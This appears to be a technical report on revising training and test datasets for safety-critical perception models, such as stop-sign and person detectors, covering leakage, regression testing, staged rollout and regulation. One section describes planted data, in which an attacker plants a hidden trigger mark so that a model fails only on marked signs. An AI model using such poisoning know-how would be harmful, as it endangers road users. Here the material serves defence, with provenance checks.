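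It is harder to tell whether the training set lacks a condition or the model failed to learn it. Suppose the training set contains 400 pictures of snow-covered signs. If the detector misses 2% of those but 30% of new ones, it has fitted the 400 pictures too closely, and more varied pictures should help. If it also misses 28% of the 400, it hasn't learned even the examples it had, and another 400 may change little. The fault may lie in the model, or in a pre-processing step that shrinks the images until a distant sign is only a few red pixels. Bad labels could produce the same result. If some labellers followed Hawkins and boxed the whole sign, while others boxed only the visible part, the detector learned from contradictory examples.

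*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, by Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, describes work at Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, on a detector that stops a robot arm when a person comes near. The team sorted the detector's dangerous misses into three groups by cause and matched responses to each. Some people were partly out of sight, for example behind a box they were carrying, so the team filmed from several angles. Others were crouching or bending, and for these the team chose a conventional motion detector that needs no training data. For unusual clothing, such as a fire-protection suit, they suggested more varied training images. More images were also an option for the unusual poses, so knowing the cause narrows the choice of response but doesn't determine it. The team planned to evaluate these remedies in a later round of development.

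Adding images may not fix what caused the gap. IEC's *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices* (2026) is a specification for managing the data behind medical AI. If a dataset fails a check, the specification requires the manufacturer to document whether the data fell short of the requirements, a requirement was missing or the process went wrong. In the stop-sign example, the requirements didn't include snow, but the collection drives may also have taken place only between April and October. Winter drives would also capture low sun and road salt on the lens before either causes a failure.

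### From one clip to a new dataset version

IEC divides data management into six stages: requirements, planning, acquisition, development, provisioning (supplying the data to its users) and decommissioning. BSI explains that development is a continuing cycle, because changes in patients or clinical practice can make old data unsuitable. It also describes the specification as deliberately high-level, so manufacturers have to choose their own methods. ISO's dataset life cycle for cars ends with maintenance and doesn't include decommissioning.

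The engineers should amend the dataset requirement before they collect anything. Hawkins's conditions already include signs that are 10% or 50% obscured, but a dataset could satisfy them even if branches were the only thing obscuring the signs. A better requirement would name snow and specify how many examples to include, such as 300 stop signs at different places with snow over 10% to 50% of the face. To look for related gaps, the team could use a hazard and operability study, one of the methods Abbaspour and colleagues describe. In such a study, experts apply guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of a design. They might also think of mud and stickers when they apply "less" to the visible area of a sign.

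The engineers should then collect similar items, using triggers and searches of stored recordings. They should include signs the detector found and signs it missed, other kinds of sign under snow, and snowy streets with no sign at all. If every snowy picture contained a stop sign, the detector could learn to report one whenever a pole had snow on it. Kurzidem and colleagues warn of a similar problem with light, when all the good examples come from daytime and all the bad ones from night.

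Labelling is a common source of mistakes. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, identified 18 recurring problems in labelling for automated driving, including wrong classes, badly drawn boxes and ambiguous instructions. For a sign under snow, a picture of the same sign on a clear day would show labellers where its edges are. Labellers also have to be sure before they label a frame as containing no sign. Liang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *WeVisOne-VL*, describe building the data for a general vision model at the Chinese company Tencent. Because a detector that returns nothing may have missed its target, they review the whole image before accepting that an object is absent. If the model disagrees with a label, they review the case before changing the label, and they leave unresolved cases out of training.

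Hawkins has people check a random sample of the boxes. By the 3/n rule, finding no mistakes in 300 randomly chosen labels would support the conclusion that the labelling error rate is below about 1%.

The team then assigns each item to a dataset and checks that the dataset meets the amended requirement. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a requirement for at least 10,000 images, all labelled. A set of 11,000 images fails if only 9,500 have labels. Software can check this. But 10,000 labelled frames from a single street would pass, so the snow requirement should count places instead of frames. Combinations of conditions are harder to cover. If the team adds three levels of snow to Hawkins's list, the number of combinations triples from 1,728 to 5,184. Some of those can't occur, and the team has to decide which of the others matter most, such as snow in the dark.

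When the data passes these checks, the team freezes it as a new version. A useful record would list each item's label, source, camera and digital fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters the file. Liang and colleagues also record which version of the model exposed each error and how people reviewed it. With these records, an engineer can rebuild the exact dataset behind a test result.

Finally, the team traces the change to the safety requirement. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* stresses that traceability in ISO/PAS 8800 runs in both directions. An assessor can start from the requirement to detect signs in 95% of frames and find the snow images that support it, and an engineer who discovers a batch of wrong labels in those images can find the safety claims that depend on them. Until a better detector is ready, the developers should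 also report the weakness to the team responsible for the whole vehicle, which could limit the vehicle's speed in snow.

### Training or testing

Engineers disagree about whether new items should go in the training set or the test set. Training on them may remove a known danger sooner, but without similar items in the test set, engineers can't show that the danger is gone. The choice matters mainly when such items are scarce. Suppose engineers find 300 snow-covered stop signs at different places and want to show, with 95% confidence, that the detector misses fewer than 5% of such signs. They need at least 59 test signs and no misses. A detector with a true miss rate of 2% would pass that test only about 30% of the time, because 0.98⁵⁹ is about 0.30. With 181 test signs, it could miss up to four and would pass about 70% of the time, but only 119 signs would be left for training.

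It seems best to reserve enough real items for the test first, then use staged or synthetic images to fill gaps in the training data. If synthetic snow in the training images is unrealistic, a test on real snow should reveal the problem. Training on the real items and testing on staged or synthetic ones is riskier. Abbaspour and colleagues propose adding simulated scenes to a test set to check whether a system mistakes shadows for obstacles. This is better than no test, but a pass shows only that the system copes with simulated shadows.

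Some items are suitable only for testing. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, note that test data can include items chosen for a specific purpose that would be inappropriate in training. A clip from a broken camera might be one example, since it could test whether pre-processing rejects bad images. The clip that started the revision is also useful for checking that the fix works, but the engineers have studied it closely, so it can't give an unbiased estimate of performance.

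### The field mix or the dangerous cases

Another dispute is whether a dataset should match the mix of inputs in the field or contain extra dangerous cases. Even matching the field takes more data than it may seem. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 images has 1,000 taken at night, and 40% of driving now happens at night. Adding 3,000 night images gives 4,000 out of 13,000, which is only 31%, because each new image also enlarges the dataset. If the engineers add x night images and nothing else:

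(1,000 + x)/(10,000 + x) = 0.40, so x = 5,000

The new dataset has 6,000 night images out of 15,000. The engineers could have reached the same share with the old dataset by discarding 7,500 daytime images or counting every night image six times, but neither would have added information about night driving.

Once the mix of a test set changes, its overall result is no longer comparable with earlier ones. The table uses the miss rates of 2% by day and 12% at night from the earlier example, and adds a retrained detector:

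| Detector | Misses by day | Misses at night | Overall, 10% night | Overall, 40% night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 2% | 12% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| Retrained | 2.5% | 8% | 3.05% | 4.7% |

On the new dataset, the retrained detector is clearly better overall than the old one. Comparing its 4.7% there with the old detector's 3% on the old dataset would misleadingly suggest that retraining had done harm. The overall figure also hides that the retrained detector is worse by day than the old one. Results for each condition show both the improvement and the decline, and engineers can reweight them if the share of night driving changes again.

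There is a good case for adding extra examples of rare and dangerous conditions to the training data, because a model may learn little from a handful of them. Hawkins's rule that each sign should have the same number of examples applies to the development data but not to the verification data. IEC also allows acceptance criteria to differ between datasets, for instance when one is used for robustness tests.

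However, extra examples can distort the model's probabilities. Suppose half of the training frames contain a stop sign, compared with 1 in 200 on the road, and the detector gives a certain frame a 90% probability of containing one. That means odds of 9 to 1, in a world where half of all frames have a sign. On the road, the odds before looking at the frame are 1 to 199, so the corrected odds are:

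9 × 1/199 ≈ 0.045, or a probability of about 4%

Without this correction, the car might brake for many signs that aren't there. The calculation assumes that frames with signs look the same in training as on the road, and that frames without signs do too. Engineers can avoid this assumption by choosing the detector's threshold on validation data with the same mix of frames as in the field.

### Leakage between datasets

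Leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the model during its development, for example when frames from one video are in both the training and test sets. Field data increases this risk because cars return to the same places. A car that passes the same stop sign every morning could supply hundreds of clips of it in a year.

Suppose a detector finds 98% of signs at places that appear in its training data and 90% at new places. If three quarters of the test clips come from familiar places, its score is:

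0.75 × 98% + 0.25 × 90% = 96%

That would meet a 95% requirement. It may be the right figure for cars that spend three quarters of their time on those familiar roads. But in a town with no training data, the detector would find only 90% and fail the requirement.

Researchers use two public driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, to test systems that draw maps from sensor data. According to a study cited by Abbaspour and colleagues, both datasets often include the same locations in their training and test data. When the study's researchers separated the data by location, performance dropped significantly, and some earlier conclusions about which designs worked best became doubtful.

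To prevent this, engineers can divide the map into squares and permanently assign each one to training or testing, so that later clips from the same square go to the same dataset. However, clips from one journey can share the same light, weather and smear on the lens even if they come from different squares. Grouping all clips that share either a place or a journey would soon put a whole city into one group, because journeys overlap. It is simpler to reserve entire towns for testing.

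In medicine, developers should keep all of a patient's scans in one dataset, because the scans show the same anatomy and perhaps the same pacemaker. This includes scans from later years, so a hospital that removes patients' names needs to keep a code that links their records. Scans from different patients can also share a scanner and its settings, so developers have to keep all the data from some hospitals out of training to estimate how well a model will work at a new hospital.

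Software can help find overlaps that are missing from the records. One method that Abbaspour and colleagues cite gives similar images similar short codes, then compares the codes in the training and test sets. This should find copies and neighbouring frames, but it may miss the same sign photographed from another lane at night.

Test data can also leak if it is used to choose the detector's threshold, so Liang and colleagues keep a fixed monitoring set that they don't use for training or for choosing the threshold.

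### Why test sets age

Engineers often add failures from the field to the test set so they will notice if a new model repeats them. But the test set then no longer estimates how often a model fails in use. Suppose a test set starts with 10,000 randomly chosen frames containing stop signs, and a stop-sign detector misses the sign in 300 of them, or 3%. If engineers add 1,000 frames that this detector missed in the field, it now misses 1,300 of 11,000, or 11.8%, although its performance on the road hasn't changed.

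The added frames also give a new detector an unfair advantage, because the engineers selected them from the old detector's errors. A new detector might also miss 3% of random frames, but only half of the frames that the old detector missed. It would then miss about 500 of the added frames and 300 of the others, or 7.3% in total. It would look much better than the old detector, even though it misses just as many signs on the road.

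Kurzidem and colleagues' detector missed 1,897 of the 7,532 people in their test set, or about 25%, but this result can be far from the miss rate in ordinary use because they deliberately included difficult cases, such as people who were almost completely covered. They calculated that the chance of missing a person in nine frames in a row would be below one in 100,000, because 0.2518⁹ is about 0.000004. As they point out, this requires the errors in different frames to be independent. Their target was a number of dangerous failures per hour, so they would also need to know how often people approach the robot.

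Engineers should keep two kinds of test separate. A fresh random sample of field inputs estimates the current error rate. A suite of past failures shows whether old problems have returned, and engineers should report its results case by case instead of combining them with the random sample's results into one percentage.

The random sample has to be fresh because a test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose engineers test 20 detectors on the same 500 frames, and each detector's true miss rate is 3%. If their errors are unrelated, the lowest measured miss rate will average about 1.6%, purely by luck. A new sample, drawn after the engineers have chosen a detector, would give about 3% again. The random sample should include familiar places as often as the cars visit them, since it is meant to estimate errors in actual use. The reserved towns separately test how well the detector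 performs in new places. After the test, engineers can add the random sample to the training set, except for frames from the reserved towns, as long as they draw another sample before the next test.

### When to retire old items

Age alone is a poor reason to remove images, though some engineers would remove old ones so that the data resembles current roads more closely. A five-year-old picture of a snow-covered sign still shows how snow changes a sign's appearance, and a model trained without such pictures may become worse at recognising these signs. If a manufacturer fits a new camera, images from the old one remain relevant while cars with that camera are still in use. A change in the law may require new labels instead of new images, as with the hand-held stop boards.

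The case is stronger for retiring items that no longer match any input the component can receive, or whose origin and labels nobody can check. One researcher told Saeeda and colleagues that older datasets become outdated or inconsistent without proper metadata. IEC includes validity periods for data and a decommissioning stage, so a manufacturer could set a date for reviewing each group of items.

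The manufacturer should usually move retired items from the active dataset to an archive rather than delete them, because the assurance argument for cars already on the road may depend on them. If privacy law requires a clip to be deleted, the manufacturer should record which dataset versions contained it, so that engineers know which results they can no longer reproduce exactly.

### Corrupted and planted data

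Manufacturers don't control the places where field data comes from, and some of the data will be wrong. Most errors are probably accidental. If a clock fault pairs a camera frame with a lidar reading taken half a second later, a car travelling at 20 metres per second will have moved 10 metres in between. Saeeda and colleagues list such synchronisation problems.

An attacker could also plant data, for example by altering real signs where cars will film them or by sending false recordings from a modified car. The attacker might want the model to work normally except when a sign carries a particular mark. Tests on ordinary signs would be unlikely to reveal this, because those signs don't carry the mark.

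Small collections of rare cases are especially vulnerable to false data. Suppose engineers have 2,000 genuine clips of snow-covered signs, and an attacker with 20 cars sends 50 false clips from each. The 1,000 false clips would make up a third of the collection, even if the fleet has millions of cars. If the manufacturer accepted at most two clips per car, the attacker could supply only 40, or about 2% of the collection.

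IEC uses the term "data of unknown provenance" for data without adequate records of how someone collected it, and counts authenticity among its data quality characteristics. Before a car manufacturer admits a clip to a dataset, it could check that:

- the clip has a valid digital signature from a known car, and the file hasn't changed since;
- its time, place and speed agree with one another and with maps, weather records and other sensors;
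- it isn't a copy of an existing clip;
- no single car or place supplies too large a share of the new data;
- people who haven't seen the proposed label choose the same one.

A signature identifies the car that sent the file but doesn't show that the scene was genuine, since a camera that hasn't been tampered with can still film an altered sign. A mismatch doesn't prove an attack either, because the map may be out of date and a real failure can look strange. The manufacturer should therefore store suspicious clips separately until someone has examined them, since automatic deletion would also remove some of the rare cases it wants to collect.

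Engineers can also check a new batch by training one model with it and another without it, then comparing the two on data they already trust. This could reveal a general drop in performance, but probably not a weakness that appears only when an input contains a hidden mark. If they discover planted clips later, they can use the version records to find which datasets include the clips and which models were trained on them.

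### Evidence from companies

Published accounts suggest that practice in the car industry is less orderly than the standards describe. Saeeda and colleagues interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes in Europe between October 2024 and April 2025. One of the 18 problems they found was a missing feedback loop. A quality expert at a labelling company said that teams repeated their mistakes because they couldn't adjust their approach during the work. Another expert pointed out that nobody can write labelling instructions for situations that are still unknown. The interviews show that these problems recur across companies, but not how many labels are wrong or how many failures result.

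In *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) studied how companies apply ISO/PAS 8800. Some practitioners they interviewed knew the specification, but companies largely lacked formal procedures for following it. They also explain that late dataset corrections can take far more time than rewriting code, because the company may have to collect new data, retrain the model and verify it again if a dataset fails to meet its criteria. The study was small, and ISO had published the specification only about 18 months before the thesis appeared, so companies may still be developing these procedures.

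The most detailed description of routine dataset revision in this report comes from Liang and colleagues at Tencent, whose vision model isn't a safety-critical product. Their collection has more than 100 million images and about 3.6 billion bounding boxes, so people can't review every error. After each round of training, they group the model's errors by features such as object size, occlusion and type of failure, remove duplicates and select representative cases for review. They collect more images when the model misses objects, and send faulty boxes back for correction. They also keep near-duplicate images in the same dataset from one version to the next. They don't report how much each rule improves the model.

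## When may a revised dataset lead to a new release?

Once the developers of the stop-sign detector have revised their datasets, they can retrain it within days, but engineers disagree about how much evidence they need before installing the new model in cars. Some would release a better model as soon as it passes its tests, because every week of delay keeps cars driving with a known fault. Others would repeat most of the original approval, because the earlier test results may not hold for the retrained model.

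The best argument for frequent release is the harm that happens during the wait. Suppose a known fault causes one dangerous incident per million miles, and the fleet drives two million miles a week. If extra checks take 12 weeks, the fleet will have about 24 incidents in that time. Now suppose that a model released without those checks has a 10% chance of a new fault that causes ten incidents per million miles, and that the manufacturer needs four weeks to notice and withdraw it. The expected number of new incidents is:

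0.10 × 10 × 2 × 4 = 8

On these invented numbers, early release is better on average. But one time in ten it causes 80 incidents, more than three times as many as waiting would have. The result also depends on the 10% figure, which nobody can measure before release. If the manufacturer can keep its cars off snowy roads while it waits, it avoids most of the 24 incidents and has much less reason to release early.

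The best argument for controlled release is that test evidence applies only to the model that was tested. When engineers change a line of ordinary code, they can often trace which functions depend on it and retest those. Retraining can change every weight in a network, so adding a few thousand pictures of snow may also change its outputs on dry roads. If the old model made no errors in three million independent trials, its error rate is probably below one in a million, but those trials don't establish the same for the retrained model.

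Some of that evidence can still carry over. Let f be the share of inputs that the new model fixes, and r the share that it gets wrong although the old model got them right. Then:

new error rate = old error rate − f + r ≤ old error rate + r

The team therefore only has to show that r is small. For yes-or-no answers, it can do this in shadow mode by labelling only the disagreements. But to show that r is below one in a million, the team would need about three million independent frames without a regression, and few retrained models would meet that standard.

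### An update that fixes 400 errors and adds 150

A regression is a case that the old model handled correctly and the new model gets wrong. Suppose engineers run both models on the same 10,000 test frames:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 9,250 | 150 |
| Old model wrong | 400 | 200 |

The old model makes 600 errors and the new one 350, so the error rate falls from 6% to 3.5%. Yet the new model is worse on 150 frames, or 1.5% of the total. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results like these, uses only the frames on which one model was right and the other wrong:

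z = (400 − 150)/√(400 + 150) = 10.7

If the frames are independent, chance can't explain the overall improvement. The test gives no information about whether the 150 regressions are dangerous.

For that, engineers have to look at where the regressions occur. Here is one way the same totals could arise:

| Condition | Frames | Old errors | Fixed | Regressions | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
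| Snow | 500 | 250 | 230 | 5 | 25 |
| Wet road at night | 1,000 | 60 | 20 | 90 | 130 |
| All others | 8,500 | 290 | 150 | 55 | 195 |

In snow, the error rate falls from 50% to 5%, but on wet roads at night it rises from 6% to 13%. In a city without snow, the new model would make more errors overall than the old one if more than about 14% of the frames came from wet nights. The manufacturer could release the model only in snowy regions, but it would be better to find out why it makes more errors on wet nights.

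How the regressions are spread over time also matters. If the 150 frames come from 150 different approaches to a stop sign, with one bad frame in each, the vehicle would still detect every sign in its other frames. If they come from five approaches with 30 bad frames in each, it may drive past five stop signs.

Some regressions come from randomness in training rather than from the new data. Training usually starts from random weights and presents the images in random order, so two runs on the same dataset produce different models. Engineers can measure the effect of this randomness by retraining on the old dataset with a new random start. If that run alone produces 130 regressions, removing the snow pictures would do little to reduce them. They are still errors, but the remedy is a more stable training method.

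Nobody can say how often retraining causes regressions in safety-critical products, because manufacturers rarely publish frame-by-frame comparisons of old and new models. Waymo's school-bus recall shows that a software update can introduce a new fault in vehicles on public roads, but one recall isn't enough to estimate a rate, and the update may not have included a retrained model.

### Testing for regressions

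The basic test compares both models on the same inputs, then breaks the results down by condition and by approach. Engineers also test on the suite of past failures, and they can set a separate limit on regressions for the most dangerous cases. To show with 95% confidence that the new model regresses on fewer than 0.1% of these dangerous cases, they need about 3,000 independent cases with no regressions among them.

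They should set these limits before they see any results, because a team that has spent three months on a new model will find it easy to argue that poor results on wet nights don't matter much. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on the danger of gathering evidence first and then building a safety argument around whatever is available, a bias linked to severe incidents in aviation.

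Tests of the detector alone can miss problems in the rest of the vehicle. Suppose the braking software ignores any sign detected with less than 90% confidence. The old model typically gave 95% for a clear sign, and the new one gives 85%. The new model may draw better boxes and make fewer errors by its developers' measure, but the car will stop at fewer signs. The team would have to recalibrate the model or change the threshold, and then test the whole vehicle.

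Developers can also reduce regressions during training by penalising the new model more heavily for errors on images that the old one got right. This usually limits how much the new model can improve on other images. It also depends on correct labels, because a wrong label can cause the old model's mistake to be counted as correct and preserved.

### Staged rollout and rollback

In a staged rollout, the manufacturer installs the new model in a small share of its vehicles, watches the results and then extends the release. If it chooses the vehicles at random within each region, the rest of the fleet serves as a comparison group that drives in the same weather and traffic. Suppose the cars with the old model brake for a nonexistent sign 100 times in 500,000 miles, and the cars with the new model do so 150 times in the same distance. The difference of 50 is 3.2 standard errors (√250 ≈ 15.8).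 A comparison with last month's figures would be much less convincing, because the weather might have changed.

Rare faults can pass through a small first stage of a release unnoticed. The citations in the school-bus case came about once per 1.2 million miles. If a manufacturer's cars drove two million miles a week and 5% of them received an update with such a fault, it would take about 36 weeks to have a 95% chance of at least one citation. Holding the release back that long would delay every other improvement in it. The small stage still limits the damage, since 5% of the cars can cause only about 5% of the incidents that a full release would.

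Rollback means reinstalling the previous version when the new one turns out to be worse. It works only if the manufacturer has kept the old model together with the thresholds, pre-processing and other software it was tested with. It also brings back the fault that prompted the update, so cars that return to the old detector have to avoid snow again. Sometimes the old version is no longer acceptable, for example if hand-held stop boards have gained legal force since its release and it does not respond to them.

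### Updating the assurance argument

An assurance argument divides a broad claim, such as "this vehicle is acceptably safe", into smaller claims that tests or field data can support. Loba and colleagues, most of them at TU Braunschweig, describe how to maintain such an argument after release. Their example is an automated truck that drives between logistics hubs. Its ODD includes motorways and slip roads but excludes heavy snowfall. The main claim is that the truck doesn't cause unreasonable risk when it leaves the ODD. To support this claim, the engineers argue that the truck measures conditions such as snowfall correctly, recognises when it has left the ODD, and then manoeuvres into a safe state.

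A safety performance indicator, such as the share of heavy snowfalls that the truck fails to detect, checks the first of these smaller claims during operation. When the indicator crosses its threshold, engineers look for the root cause, and there are two main outcomes. They may find that an assumption behind the threshold was wrong and recalibrate it. Or they may have to make a structural update, such as narrowing the ODD or changing the sensors and then rewriting the part of the argument that depends on what changed.

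For example, suppose the engineers assumed that heavy snow occurs in 0.5% of driving hours and that the detector misses 2% of it. The truck would then drive in undetected heavy snow for one hour in 10,000, which is within the two that the safety analysis allows. Now suppose the detector misses 10% in the field. If heavy snow is as common as the engineers assumed, the figure rises to five hours in 10,000, and the design has to change. If heavy snow occurs in only 0.1% of hours, the figure is still one in 10,000, and a higher threshold is justified.

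Recalibration can be abused, because raising a threshold is far cheaper than changing a truck. Loba and colleagues expect that many violations in early commercial service will require only recalibration. This is plausible because the first thresholds rest on guesses. A reasonable safeguard would be to accept a new threshold only if someone recalculates the risk from the original limit, as in the example.

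They also insist that the argument should never be invalid while vehicles are in service. That is hard to reconcile with a root-cause analysis that takes weeks. During those weeks nobody knows whether the claim about snow detection holds, so the operator would need another safeguard, such as keeping the trucks off the road when snow is forecast.

Field evidence can also show that the general template behind an argument is incomplete. In the example, the template didn't include the claim that the truck responds after recognising an ODD exit. Loba and colleagues add the claim to the truck's argument and recommend correcting the template too, so that the next project doesn't repeat the omission. Their example illustrates the process, but they don't report how it performed on a fleet.

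*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) takes a more adversarial approach. It builds on Assurance 2.0, a method in which engineers write down objections, called defeaters, to their own claims. The team must answer each defeater or explicitly accept it as a remaining risk. For the retrained stop-sign detector, the claim might be that it performs at least as well as the old one in every declared condition. The 90 regressions on wet nights are a defeater, which the team can't answer by pointing to the lower total error.

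Chen and colleagues, who work at the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, divide the argument into three phases: requirements, verification and validation, and the period after deployment. In each phase they look for gaps under six headings borrowed from manufacturing: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. They also point out that maintaining arguments by hand takes a lot of time and leads to inconsistencies when a system changes quickly. In practice, this limits how often a company can release a new model. If it can retrain every week but needs a month to recheck the affected claims, it can either release monthly or operate its cars under an argument that describes an older model.

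Two ISO documents cover different levels of the safety argument for automated driving. According to Chen and colleagues, ISO/TS 5083 provides an overall safety framework for vehicles that can drive themselves without constant human supervision in at least some conditions. Like ISO/PAS 8800, it builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ISO says that an annex of ISO/TS 5083 applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. A revised snow dataset would first change the evidence for the detector under ISO/PAS 8800, and then any claim about the whole vehicle that relies on the detector.

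### From retraining to redeployment

For the detector that missed snow-covered signs, the four steps that ISO/PAS 8800 groups under its last heading on countermeasures and retraining could work like this:

1. Re-training: the developers train on a frozen version of the revised dataset and record the settings, so that someone else can reproduce the model.
2. Re-validation: testers compare it with the old model on a fresh random sample, on the reserved towns and on past failures. They then check that the whole vehicle still meets its safety requirements.
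3. Re-approval: people who didn't develop the model compare the results with the limits set beforehand, review the changed parts of the assurance argument, and decide whether to release it and under what restrictions.
4. Re-deployment: the manufacturer installs the model in stages and keeps the old version ready.

Internal approval doesn't replace any approval the law requires. ISO also lists "continual, periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument" under a separate heading, so the argument needs review even when no alarm has gone off.

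The monitoring has to change along with the model. If a drift test compares the detector's class probabilities with a reference sample, engineers must run the new model on that sample before release. Otherwise the test will compare the new model's field outputs with the old model's reference outputs, and may raise an alarm on the first day even if the roads have not changed. A trigger classifier that reads the network's inner layers has the same problem, because retraining changes what the numbers in those layers mean. Each recording also needs the model's version number. Without it, an audit of 500 frames, half from each model, would give only a combined miss rate, not a separate rate for each model.

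### What the rules require

Ashmore and colleagues distinguish two ways to update a deployed model. Developers can retrain it offline and install the result as maintenance, or the system can keep learning while it operates. Regulators treat the two differently. The table compares four sets of rules:

| Rules | Data to collect | Changes that need approval | Between detection and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
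| US FDA, medical devices | Reports of deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions, plus any monitoring in the approved plan | Significant changes outside the plan | Report within 30 days, or 5 working days if the public is at urgent risk |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems such as many medical devices | Performance data throughout the system's lifetime | Substantial modifications | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system |
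| EASA, aviation | Reports of safety occurrences; proposed objectives add monitoring of inputs and outputs | Every change to an approved design | Report within 72 hours; EASA can order action |
| UN, automated lane keeping | Safety-relevant incidents and a log of key events in each car | Updates that affect the approved system | Report critical incidents and manage the safety gap |

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closest to a compromise between frequent and controlled release. Under a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer asks the FDA to approve future changes along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. FDA guidance from December 2024 covers data, retraining, performance tests and update procedures. If a retrained model stays within the plan and passes the agreed tests,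 the manufacturer can release it without another application.

For a chest X-ray model, such a plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided that the model still finds 90% of cases and doesn't get more than two percentage points worse for any group of patients. The manufacturer would have agreed to those limits before seeing the results. But a plan covers only changes that someone foresaw, and field data is most useful when it reveals something nobody expected. If Hawkins's detector had been a medical device, its list of conditions wouldn't have included snow, and a plan based on that list might not have allowed the fix.

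Similarly, *Article 43* of the EU's AI Act, in the text published by the EU's AI Act Service Desk, requires a new conformity assessment after a high-risk system is substantially modified. It exempts changes to systems that keep learning in use if the provider determined those changes in advance. *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that can make a product count as a new system. Its examples don't include retraining the same architecture on a revised dataset, and providers will need guidance on this. Guidelines on substantial modification are in preparation, according to a document on IPEX, the information exchange of the EU's parliaments.

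*Article 72* requires providers to collect, document and analyse data on their systems' performance throughout their lifetime, and to use it to check that the systems still comply. The monitoring should also cover interactions with other AI systems where relevant. *Article 15* requires developers to eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops in systems that keep learning. In the earlier hospital example, treatment halved the flagged patients' 30% risk of deterioration. If the model learns from those outcomes, it will estimate the risk for similar patients at 15%. With an alert threshold of 20%, it will stop flagging them, they will not get the extra treatment, and 30% of them will deteriorate. Retraining the model offline on the same outcomes would cause the same loop.

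Most of these duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the main high-risk requirements to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for a separate list of uses. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring plans. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* says monitoring and incident reporting began to apply to AI in regulated products on 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify these products as high-risk, and the requirements the provider would check them against, don't apply until 2028, so it is unclear what a manufacturer would have to monitor under the Act before then.

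The transition also gives manufacturers a reason not to retrain. If a system is on the market before the deadline, the manufacturer can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until its design changes significantly. If retraining counts as a significant change, a manufacturer could save a great deal of money by leaving a known but tolerable fault unfixed. The Commission could reduce this incentive by stating which dataset revisions count as maintenance.

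CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that third parties, as well as the original provider, can modify a system. For example, a hospital that substantially modifies a purchased model by retraining it on its own scans could legally become the provider. Under the amended Act, the original provider would generally have to give the hospital technical documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing.

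These articles mostly don't apply to cars and aircraft, which belong to a group of products for which the EU will write comparable requirements into each sector's own laws. The 2026 amendment moved machinery into this group, and the laws for machinery must also reflect the articles on monitoring and incident reporting. For aviation, the amendment refers only to the technical requirements, including the one on feedback loops, so aviation will keep using its own system for monitoring products in service.

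Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that its proposed framework starts by "preventing adaptive or continuous learning in safety-related AI systems". The framework also limits how critical a function the AI may perform at first. A component would therefore stay fixed between releases, and a retrained network would be a change to an approved design. Existing aviation rules classify such changes as minor or major, and either EASA or a design organisation it has authorised must approve them.

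Those rules were written for changes whose effects engineers can usually trace. A retrained network might have the same size, speed and interfaces as the old one and still behave differently on 1.5% of inputs, so it isn't obvious when such a change is minor. EASA's second proposal, on the individual aviation domains, would be the natural place to set a criterion for how much a learned component may change. The agency planned it for 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025).

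The UN's vehicle regulations apply in Europe, Japan and many other countries, but not in the US. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents and report critical ones to the authority that approved the vehicle. They must also have a process for closing safety gaps found after cars are on the road. Each car keeps a log of events such as switching the system on or off, requests for the driver to take over, and emergency manoeuvres. The log can show that takeover requests have doubled since an update. It doesn't contain the camera images that would show why, so a manufacturer that wants to revise its datasets has to collect those separately.

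Under UN Regulation 156, which covers software updates, a manufacturer must check whether an update affects anything that the authorities approved and, if it does, have the approval extended or obtain a new one before release. If an installation fails, the car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. The manufacturer needs its own rollback plan for a model that installs correctly but then misses signs on wet nights, because the restore requirement applies only to failed installations.

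The fixed deadlines in the four sets of rules are mainly for reporting. The time allowed for a repair depends on the risk, so an engineer who confirms that the model misses snow-covered signs may have a deadline for telling the authorities but none for releasing a new model. The manufacturer can restrict driving in snow the same day and retrain under less pressure. If the fault occurs in all weather, the manufacturer can only roll back the model, stop the fleet or keep driving with a known fault.
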